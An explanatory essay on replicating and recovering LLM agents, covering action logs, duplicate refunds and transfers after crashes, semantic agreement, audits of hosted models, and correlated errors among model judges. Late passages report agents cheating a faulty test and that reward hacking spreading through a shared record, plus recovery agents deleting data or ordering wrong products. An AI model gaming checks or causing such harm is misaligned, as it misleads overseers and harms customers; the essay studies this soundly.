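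The log takes little space. A token's number in the vocabulary fits in four bytes, so 10,000 tokens take 40 kilobytes. If each entry also needs 100 bytes for its slot number, ballot number and checksum, logging 20 tokens per entry adds 50 kilobytes, for a total of 90 kilobytes on each log server. Logging every token separately would take about a megabyte.

Copying the KV cache instead would involve far more data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 128 kilobytes per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens.

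### LogAct

An agent also acts on the outside world between its model calls, so recovering it takes more than continuing a text. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta addressed this in April 2026 with LogAct. They argue that logging only an agent's inputs isn't enough because the agent isn't deterministic. If a recovering agent called the model again on the same inputs, it might get different actions from the ones it had already taken. So LogAct also logs the model's outputs, the actions it proposes and their results.

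Each entry has a type, and each component of the agent may read and write only certain types. The agent works in a cycle of four stages:

| Stage | Component | What it reads | What it adds to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Driver | A message or the last result | The model's output and the action it proposes, called an intention |
| Vote | Voters | The intention | Votes for or against it |
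| Decision | Decider | The votes | A commit or an abort |
| Execution | Executor | The commit | The result of the action |

LogAct's voters, unlike Paxos replicas, decide whether an action may go ahead. The log can run on replicated storage, so it stays available when a machine fails.

The components recover in different ways. The Driver's state is the conversation, so a new Driver loads a snapshot and replays the logged model outputs without calling the model. Two active Drivers would propose duplicate actions, so a new Driver first adds a log entry that shuts out the old one. If this entry gets slot 9 and a late intention from the old Driver gets slot 10, every component ignores that intention. Two Deciders can safely run at once because they apply the same rule to the same votes and add the same decision twice.

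The Executor is harder to recover because it may have crashed halfway through an action. When it restarts, it adds a special result to the log instead of repeating the action, because each action is meant to happen at most once. The Driver passes this result to the model, which proposes steps to find out what happened and make any repairs.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on an agent that computed a checksum for each of 2,000 folders. In the eighth run, the agent's code was unusually slow, and they stopped it after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent took 31 seconds to read the original agent's logged intentions, find the completed work and replace the slow method of listing files. It then processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds, about 290 times as fast per folder as the original agent.

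The speed came from better code, since the original agent had chosen a slow method. The log held the program that agent had been running but not the number 1,184, which the recovery agent got by counting the finished folders in the output file. Checksums are also safe to compute twice. A half-finished set of refunds would be a harder test, particularly if the bank offered no way to list those already issued. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that recovery by a model will restore a clean state.

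Logging costs little in this system too. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, of which 70 were the system prompt.

### Durable workflows and ActiveGraph

Companies already use similar records for ordinary software. Systems such as Temporal and Restate, which run long business processes that must survive crashes, record the result of each nondeterministic operation. After a crash, they reuse those results instead of repeating the operations.

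Balakrishnan and colleagues see two obstacles to using these systems for agents. The developer must lay out the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its next step as it goes. For each step, the developer must also write an action that reverses it, such as canceling a payment.

The first obstacle seems smaller than the second. A loop that calls the model, runs the tool it names and repeats is a fixed program, and the model's replies can be recorded with the other results. But if the model writes new code for each task, nobody has prepared a way to undo what that code does.

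ActiveGraph, which Nakajima described in May 2026, rebuilds an agent's whole state from its log. It stores each model reply under a hash of the full request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. During replay, the agent's code runs again, and any request whose hash is already stored gets the recorded reply without a new model call. Nakajima states that only the replay is deterministic. The first run calls a live model and could have gone differently.

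A demonstration with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produced byte-identical logs each time it ran. All the replies came from recorded files, so this tested the replay system but not the behavior of a live model.

The same records let a developer branch an old run. If a run has 200 steps and the developer changes a setting at step 150, the new branch copies the earlier steps and calls the model only from step 150 on. This is like the failover at token 600, except that the developer chooses where to continue.

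Nakajima later qualified these claims in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), which distinguishes seven meanings of "replay", from reproducing the same bytes to finding the outside world as the log implies. Even without a model, a new run may produce a different log. In one example, two pieces of code react to the same event and set the same variable, one to 1 and the other to 2, so the final value depends on which runs last.

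### Actions with no recorded result

The same work examined 5,540 agent logs and every point where a log could be cut off and the run continued. Of 317,296 such points, 36,251, or about 11%, fell between a model request and its result. Continuing from there is unsafe because the log doesn't show whether the request succeeded. At another 120,969 points, continuing is safe only if the agent reuses the recorded result instead of repeating the call. The logs also contained 121 actual branches. They copied their shared history correctly, but none was made after an action that affected the outside world, so they don't test the hardest case.

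Repeating a refund pays the customer twice, which is worse than the money wasted by repeating a model call. Logging the result before acting doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent logs "refund paid" and crashes before paying, the log contains a payment that never happened.

An agent can at least record what it is about to do before doing it, so that its successor can use the record to see what to check. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a system that does this before every call. After a crash, the system stops by default if the record shows an attempt to change something outside the agent but no result. An operator can tell it to retry, but if k calls were in progress at the time of the crash, up to k actions may happen twice.

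*Nexus* (2026) reports a direct test of four recovery methods, with six runs of each. In each run, an agent had to perform six actions on an outside service and crashed after the third took effect but before recording it. All 24 runs produced the correct final output, but the service recorded 174 actions when there should have been 144.

The 30 extra actions match what one would expect from the four methods. The six runs without a log would repeat three actions each, and the twelve runs with a log but no protection against repeats would repeat one each. The last six runs used a service that recognized repeats, so they would add none. A shop that checked only the agent's final report would have missed every duplicate.

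Idempotency keys can prevent such duplicates, but according to *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), they don't show whether the original action succeeded. In the paper's tests, some outcomes remained unclear unless the agent queried the service after a failure.

A model that writes the request again may also change the key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a state saved just before a bank transfer. The agent wrote a new reference number, so the bank treated the second request as a new transfer. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The trials used only one model, Qwen3-32B. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites another study in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

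*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. This fails if the model changes a detail or the retry comes too late. Logging the complete request before sending it is more reliable, because the standby can then resend that request with its original key instead of asking the model to write a new request.

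Recovery can also cause errors other than repeated actions. Trofimov and Novikov studied agents whose code had failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that about 25% of the recoveries left harm behind, with a 95% interval of 16% to 34%. In a third of the harmful cases, the agent deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. An idempotency key offers little protection against these errors. Most of the cases came from older models and a simulated shopping service, so the rate may differ for current agents. But the risk applies to any system that, like LogAct, asks a model to work out the repair.

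### The next customer

Storing the model's outputs in a replicated log gives the shop a single agreed record of each conversation. Every up-to-date replica has the same text, a standby can continue the conversation after a crash, and an auditor can see what the model wrote and what each tool returned. The copies have token agreement on everything in the log because they copied it.

The log doesn't determine how the model will answer a message that isn't in it. Suppose the shop refunded a customer for a broken parcel yesterday, and today another customer sends the same complaint with a different order number. ActiveGraph would reuse yesterday's reply only if the hash of the whole request matched, and the new order number changes the hash. The leader must therefore call the model again, and the model may refuse this time. If it does, every replica will record that the shop approved one refund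 and refused the other.

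## Agreement in meaning or in statistics instead of identical text

If the shop's policy allows either a refund or a replacement for a broken parcel, one copy of the refund agent may choose the refund and another the replacement, and both would be right. A comparison of their texts or actions would count this difference as a failure. Jun He and Deying Yu argue that identical output is the wrong standard for AI agents.

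### The case against identical text

He and Yu make the argument in *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*. It has four steps:

1. Classical replication assumes that every correct replica is deterministic.
2. An agent built on a language model interprets a goal, using a model whose outputs vary and whatever context it has retrieved.
3. Several different actions can be correct. If a disk is filling up, one agent may propose deleting a temporary directory and another may propose clearing a cache. Both actions are safe and useful, but they lead to different states.
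4. Replicas should therefore agree that a proposed action is admissible, instead of all having to propose the same one.

Step 2 is not always true, because fixed kernels, logged inputs and matching hardware can make a model deterministic. Step 3 is hard to dispute. He and Yu reach step 4 by saying that designers must otherwise turn the agent into a rigid script or bypass the safety mechanisms of replication. They omit a third option, which is to log one copy's choice and have the others adopt it.

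He and Yu write the admissible set as

Adm(s, i, C, P, E)

Here s is the state of the system, i the request, C the observed context, P the policies, and E everything the agent remembers, has retrieved or has concluded. The set contains every correct and safe pair of an action and its reasoning. In their account, classical replication is the special case in which the set has exactly one member. That describes only correct classical programs, because a buggy deterministic program also gives exactly one output.

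A semantic quorum forms when enough independent verifiers certify a proposed action and the reasoning behind it. They check that the action serves the request without unrelated side effects and complies with policy, and that the reasoning rests on authentic evidence.

A semantic quorum guarantees less than a Paxos quorum. Any two Paxos quorums share a replica, which prevents a second command from being chosen for the same slot. A verifier that belongs to two semantic quorums can correctly approve both the refund and the replacement, because both are admissible. The shop therefore still needs ordinary consensus to choose one action, or the customer could get both the money and a new parcel. If the shop's policy leaves refunds to the agent's discretion, a semantic quorum could also certify one copy's approval and another copy's refusal of the same request.

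### Exact evidence and compatible beliefs

He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, apply the idea to what agents remember. They call the method epistemic state replication, and it divides a replica's knowledge into two parts:

K = (L, B)

L is a log of evidence, such as measurements and completed transactions. It is identical on every correct replica, and an ordinary protocol such as Raft keeps it that way. B contains the agent's beliefs, including its summaries, plans and conclusions, with links from each belief to the evidence or earlier beliefs that support it. Beliefs may differ between replicas as long as they are compatible:

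d(E(S_A), E(S_B)) ≤ ε

In this formula, the function E extracts the practical meaning of a replica's state S, d measures the distance between two meanings, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A designer could implement E with fixed rules, a program that extracts certain fields, a trained classifier, a numerical measure of text similarity, or human review.

The links between beliefs help when a belief turns out to be false. Suppose a network fault leads an agent to believe that a database has crashed, so it shuts the database down. If an engineer restarts the database but the agent still holds the false belief, it will shut the database down again. The system by He and Yu removes the false belief and everything derived from it, then tries to rebuild any conclusion that also had other support.

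In a reported simulation, five replicas running three older models managed 100 simulated services. Removing false beliefs reduced repeated faults from 6.4 to 0.15 per failure. Sharing only conclusions, instead of full reasoning traces, raised throughput from 2.6 to 12.4 transactions per second.

Both figures come from a single recorded run. He and Yu did not keep the exact prompts, sampling settings, random seeds or fault rates, and they claim only that the design is feasible. The alternative in the fault comparison was also easy to beat, because it left the false belief in the agents' memory. Neither figure measures how often the system judged compatibility correctly.

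### Why close is weaker than equal

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Closeness within a threshold doesn't work this way. Suppose copies count as compatible when their proposed refunds differ by at most $5. If A proposes $40, B $45 and C $50, then A matches B and B matches C, but A and C are $10 apart. In a chain of n copies where each matches the next, the two ends can differ by as much as

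(n − 1)ε

With five copies, that is $20. Comparing every pair prevents this but takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or ten for five copies. Comparing every copy with one reference takes fewer comparisons, but two copies can then differ by up to 2ε.

He and Yu's protocol checks whether a new set of beliefs is compatible with those of a majority of replicas. The replicas that accept it are within 2ε of each other, but if only three of five accept, the other two could be any distance away. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) relates agreement in meaning to an older problem in distributed computing called approximate agreement, in which replicas settle on values that are close but need not be identical.

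A single copy can drift over time in the same way. Suppose it rewrites its summary of a customer's history after every conversation and checks each version only against the one before. After 100 rewrites, the summary can be 100ε away from the original. Checking each version against the evidence log instead would prevent this, which is a good reason to keep the log exact.

The induction behind the replication theorem also fails when states are only close. It relies on equal states giving equal next states, and compatible states can lead to incompatible actions. If the shop pays refunds of up to $50 automatically, a copy whose state records a $49 order will pay, while a copy whose state records $51 will refer the refund to a supervisor. A smaller ε makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out, because two very close amounts can still fall on opposite sides of the limit.

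To address this, He and Yu also define compatibility in terms of actions. One version requires the copies to choose equivalent, permitted actions for the current request. This does little to ensure that they will agree on the next request. For example, two copies may both ask the customer for a photo, then disagree about what it shows.

Their theorem about long-run agreement avoids the problem by assumption. It supposes that each shared update multiplies the distance between two copies' beliefs by at most γ, where γ is less than 1, and that errors add at most δ on average. The expected distance then eventually falls to at most

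δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.1. Even then, the theorem allows the distance to exceed 0.2 up to half the time. He and Yu call the assumption strong and say it does not hold for language model reasoning in general. They expect it to hold only under strict conditions, such as a limited vocabulary and explicit rules for resolving contradictions. Without these, new evidence can push two copies further apart.

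### Models and rules as judges

If a language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing, its verdict may depend on the batch, the hardware or the random seed. Two replicas could then reach different verdicts on the same pair of answers. They can log one verdict and share it, but a later check of the same answers may give a different result.

Using several judges can reduce mistakes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) tests a system in which a varied group of models must approve changes to computing infrastructure. A single judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, compared with 0.3% for the group. The test left out ambiguous scenarios, where judges would probably disagree most. Median approval times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on risk. Adding judges helps less when they share the same errors, a danger that *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) examines.

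A defender of semantic agreement can reply that ordinary code can check many important properties without a model, such as whether an order exists, whether its record is marked "damaged", whether the refund is within the limit, and whether the shop has already paid it. If the code takes all these facts from the log, it is a deterministic state machine, so every replica reaches the same verdict. The check could serve as one of the voters in LogAct. Fixed categories such as "pay", "refuse" and "escalate" also avoid the drift that distances allow, because two answers are either in the same category or not.

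This reply works for narrow properties. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a telecom agent that read that a line's contract had ended but restored the line. The benchmark scored this as a success, but checking the whole run against the rules caught the violation. Such rules cover an agent's actions, not the information it had, so they can miss an agent that acts on a fact after reading a correction to it. Similarly, if a model looked at a photo to decide whether to mark the parcel "damaged", the shop's code checks only what the model wrote.

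### The same distribution with different answers

A company may want to know whether a cheaper host really runs the same model, or whether a service still behaves as it did last month. For this it needs to compare distributions of answers, and two particular answers don't have to match, even in meaning.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed this as a statistical test. An auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the service, and collects several answers from each. The test then asks whether answers from different sources are less alike than answers from the same source. It measures the likeness k of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the sources is

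D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and E now means an average over many pairs.

Suppose every answer is a single word, "approve" or "refuse". The trusted copy approves 60% of the time and the service 95%. Two answers from the trusted copy match 52% of the time, two from the service match 90.5% of the time, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the service 59% of the time. The distance is 0.52 + 0.905 − 2 × 0.59 = 0.245. If both sources approve 60% of the time, all three match rates are 52% and the distance is zero, although individual answers can conflict.

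A measured distance is rarely exactly zero, because the samples are random. One way to allow for this is to shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and count how often the shuffled answers give a distance at least as large as the measured one.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median chance of detecting a changed model was 77.4%. The changes included quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. The same test flagged 11 of the 31 hosted Llama services, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

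The test can miss a real difference in three main ways:

- **The measure ignores combinations.** Suppose one service answers "approve, $40" or "refuse, $0" equally often, and another answers "approve, $0" or "refuse, $40" equally often. Each word and each amount is equally common in its position on both services, so D is zero, although the services never give the same answer.
- **The prompts may not reveal it.** In Gao and colleagues' audit, programming and chat prompts exposed more differences than prompts asking for continuations of Wikipedia text. A change that affects only refund decisions might appear in neither.
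- **Healthy copies can hide a faulty one.** A service usually sends requests to many copies. If a share x of them is faulty, D shrinks by a factor of x². With one faulty copy in 20, it is 400 times smaller than if all were faulty. An operator can avoid this by testing each copy separately.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for the test. It detected quantized weights in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. The distance between copies of the same model could also be large when they ran on different inference software, so an honest host could fail the test.

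Later tests improve on parts of this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests only one answer per prompt from the service and compares it with many from a trusted copy of the model. Each answer is scored by how highly the trusted copy ranked its tokens. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank among the scores. Because the prompts look like ordinary requests, a dishonest host can't easily recognize the test and switch to the correct model. The test was also better than Gao and colleagues' at detecting hosts that use a substitute model for only some requests. It requires a local copy of the model, so a customer can't use it on a model with secret weights.

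Customers can still check whether a service with secret weights has changed its model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts on which the most likely tokens are nearly tied. Such near ties, which also make copies disagree, help reveal changes because even a tiny change in the model can noticeably shift how often each token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the output text.

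When a service reveals token probabilities, monitoring is even cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. These checks can detect a change, but they don't show whether it made the answers better or worse.

### Checking tokens with a tolerance

A shared seed allows a stricter check than comparing distributions. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compared outputs token by token and found that over 98% of an honest provider's tokens typically match the trusted copy's.

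The trusted copy always continues from the provider's text, even after a mismatch, so one difference can't lead to others. A high match rate therefore doesn't mean that two copies writing separately would produce almost identical answers. At a 98% match rate per token, they would produce the same 300-token answer only about 0.2% of the time.

A high match rate alone doesn't show that the provider is running the right model, since copies with weights stored in four bits still matched on 92–93% of tokens. The check therefore also adds the shared random numbers to the logits and measures how far each mismatched token scored below the trusted copy's choice. Rounding usually causes small gaps, while a different model causes large ones more often. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest set-ups.

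This method detected four-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An eight-bit KV cache was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one mixture-of-experts model, the standard check could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the hardware matched, but not when the honest set-ups included different hardware.

The auditor needs the weights, the seed and the provider's sampling method, though greedy decoding needs no seed. A failed check doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Among five public Llama services, two with high scores used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference.

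Averaging over thousands of tokens works well for finding a systematic fault, but it can miss a single wrong decision. If "approve" and "refuse" are nearly tied, either one will pass the check. A dishonest provider could therefore choose the cheaper answer whenever the two are close.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, compares whole answers instead. The verifier runs a request again and accepts the original answer if the two answers are similar enough. If a share p of requests would fail this check, the chance that n random requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 50 passes and no failures, a verifier can be 99% confident that p is below about 9%. This holds only if the tests are a random sample of real requests and the provider can't recognize them.

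The threshold for similarity also matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, Zhou requires a score of 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose, because a model may word the same answer differently each time. Answers from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, which is above the prose threshold, so passing it may be very weak evidence of agreement. Zhou later combines four measures of similarity, but a customer would still care more about whether the refund was approved than how similar the wording was.

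### One refund under each standard

Suppose a customer reports a broken vase that cost $48 plus $4 for shipping. The shop pays refunds of up to $50 automatically and sends larger ones to a supervisor. Its policy doesn't say whether a refund includes shipping. Three copies handle the request:

- A refunds $48 and writes, "I have refunded $48."
- B refunds $48 and writes, "Your $48 is on its way."
- C includes shipping, gets $52, and sends the case to a supervisor.

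| Standard | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Fail | Fail |
| Identical action | Pass | Fail |
| Amounts within $5 | Pass | Pass |
| Both actions admissible | Pass | Pass |
| Same distribution | One answer each can't settle it | One answer each can't settle it |

Requiring identical text is too strict for A and B, since both give the customer the same refund. The $5 tolerance is too loose for A and C, since only A pays immediately. The actions of A and C are both admissible because the policy allows either reading.

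To compare distributions, the shop would have to run each copy many times. It might find that every copy leaves out shipping 70% of the time and includes it 30%. The copies would then agree in distribution, but two independent answers would still conflict 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

The shop can remove this conflict by deciding whether refunds include shipping and having ordinary code calculate the amount from the order record. If the code leaves shipping out, every copy that approves this refund will pay $48. But if the shop meant to include shipping, they will all underpay the customer by $4, and comparing the copies won't reveal the error.

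## Why copies that agree can all be wrong

Suppose the shop has three judges decide every refund request and follows the majority. Each judge gets 5% of cases wrong, and the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse". If the judges err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If three judges are each wrong on 5% of decisions and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%. But if the judges are replicas that satisfy all three premises of the replication theorem, they always give the same answer. Every vote is then unanimous, and the shop gets 5% of its decisions wrong, as it would if it paid for only one judge.

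Replication hides a crash or a faulty memory chip because such faults usually affect one machine at a time. The minimum group sizes for Paxos and Byzantine protocols are sufficient only if at most f replicas are faulty. A mistake in the weights or the system prompt affects every replica, so adding replicas doesn't help. In an example from He and Yu, who call this "correlated reasoning failure", three monitoring agents that run models from the same family all mistake a brief timeout for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary switch to a backup.

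### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one ready to take over, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the chain of events:

1. The units ran a routine that aligned them before launch. It continued for about 40 seconds of flight, which had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown on the older Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5.
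2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one number in the routine grew larger than the engineers had expected. The software tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, and the conversion failed.
3. The backup unit shut down. The active unit failed in the next 72-millisecond cycle for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out an error pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer turned the nozzles as far as they would go, and the air forces on the tilted rocket tore it apart.

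Shutting down after an error makes sense if the error comes from a random hardware fault, because the other unit can take over. The Board found that the Ariane program had a culture of planning only for such faults. The hardware of both units was working, but the software shut both down. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates.

The fault was repeatable, so simulations reproduced the failure. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed it. Such a test would have needed only one of the two units.

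### Programs written by different people

One possible remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. It works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

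Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis occurred in programs from different universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification.

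Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 700 per million for one program and 40 per million for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one per million. Critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. A NASA study used a process much closer to the one they recommended and also found that failures were not independent.

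In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million-input test, two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

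Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain probably came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

A shop could use models from different companies as its three judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer models therefore won't necessarily be more independent judges.

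Later tests found similar patterns in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but counting votes doesn't show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

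A correlation can be converted into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and so were counted as wrong, on 51 of 1,000 items. If the judges had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The test deliberately included items on which people disagree.

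An average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how well a vote will work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. When both have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, it becomes

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.36, any given pair of the shop's three judges is wrong together in about 2% of cases. If all three judges share the same mistakes, the majority is also wrong in about 2% of cases. If each pair shares a different set of mistakes, the majority is wrong three times as often, in about 5.9% of cases, which is worse than a single judge's 5%.

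In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often all the models in a group fail together. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). No voting rule could have scored above 94.8% on that test, because a vote can only select an answer that at least one model gave.

### Which kinds of variety help

Variety can come from different random seeds, prompts or models. Different seeds help only with errors that change from run to run. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on every case, independently on each run. A majority vote of three runs reduces the error rate to 0.7%. But if the model always gets the same 5% of cases wrong, rerunning it changes nothing. And if it is wrong 60% of the time on a particular kind of case, the majority of three runs is wrong 65% of the time.

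In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of variety. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The table shows the gain from a majority vote of five programs as a share of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

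| What the five programs had in common | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| The same model | 24% |
| The same programming language | 37% |
| The same style of prompt | 42% |
| Different models | 44% |

Changing the model had the largest effect, but it still achieved less than half of the possible gain. Overall, a vote of five raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%.

Using different model families doesn't always help much either. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing probes on models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Replacing a judge with a less accurate one from another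 family can cancel the benefit of less correlated errors.

Varying the seed or the prompt helps least, but it is the easiest kind of variety to replay. Seeds and prompts can be logged as inputs, and an auditor with one set of weights can rerun every vote. To rerun votes by three companies' models, the auditor needs three sets of weights and three matching servers. Each company may update its model on its own schedule, and a hosted model may no longer be available. The recorded votes still show what each judge decided, but the auditor can't use them to test what a judge would have decided if one fact had been different.

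Varied copies also make faults harder to notice. Two models from different companies rarely write the same text even when both work properly, so a difference between their outputs is not a clear sign of a fault. Copies on different chips also make faults harder to notice.

A shop can combine variety with replication by making the vote part of the state machine. Every replica then runs the same three models on each request and applies the same voting rule. If all three models are deterministic, the replicas agree, and the vote can still catch a mistake made by only one model. This triples the number of model calls on each replica. Alternatively, each model can run once per request and put its vote in the log, as voters do in LogAct.

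### What identical copies offer

If one copy mishandles refunds for gifts, every identical copy will do the same with the same input. A correction tested on one copy works on all of them. With five different models, a developer would have to test each one and might need five corrections. If a customer complains, an engineer can reproduce the decision on a spare copy without interrupting the service.

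When all copies of a model agree, a customer whom one copy wrongly refuses can't get a different answer from another. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, where each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). If all 20 employers had used identical deterministic copies of one model, their rankings would have been the same, and 75% would have got none.

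For refunds, the shop could use identical copies for the first decision and send appeals to a person or a different model. The first decisions would then be easy to test and reproduce, and a customer who appealed would get a second opinion that might not repeat the error.

### Mistakes that spread through a shared record

Judges can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The shared record was an ordinary file, not a replicated log. It listed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with a label saying whether the system had accepted it.

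Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by making their code pass the faulty test. In teams, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

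Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer labeled the submissions, it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So the results don't show how often refund agents would copy a bad decision.

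When copies use a shared log as memory, one copy's mistake may spread to the others. Paxos gives every copy the same entry, whether or not that entry is a good example to follow. If one copy approves an invalid refund and the others read that decision before handling similar requests, they may repeat it. When several models vote on a refund, the shop can reduce this risk by hiding each model's vote from the others until all have voted.

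A new log entry that marks a bad example as wrong may not be enough to correct it, since many of Vaid's agents cheated even after reading about the audit. The original entry has to stay in the log for replay and audit, but the software that prepares each copy's prompt can leave it out. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.
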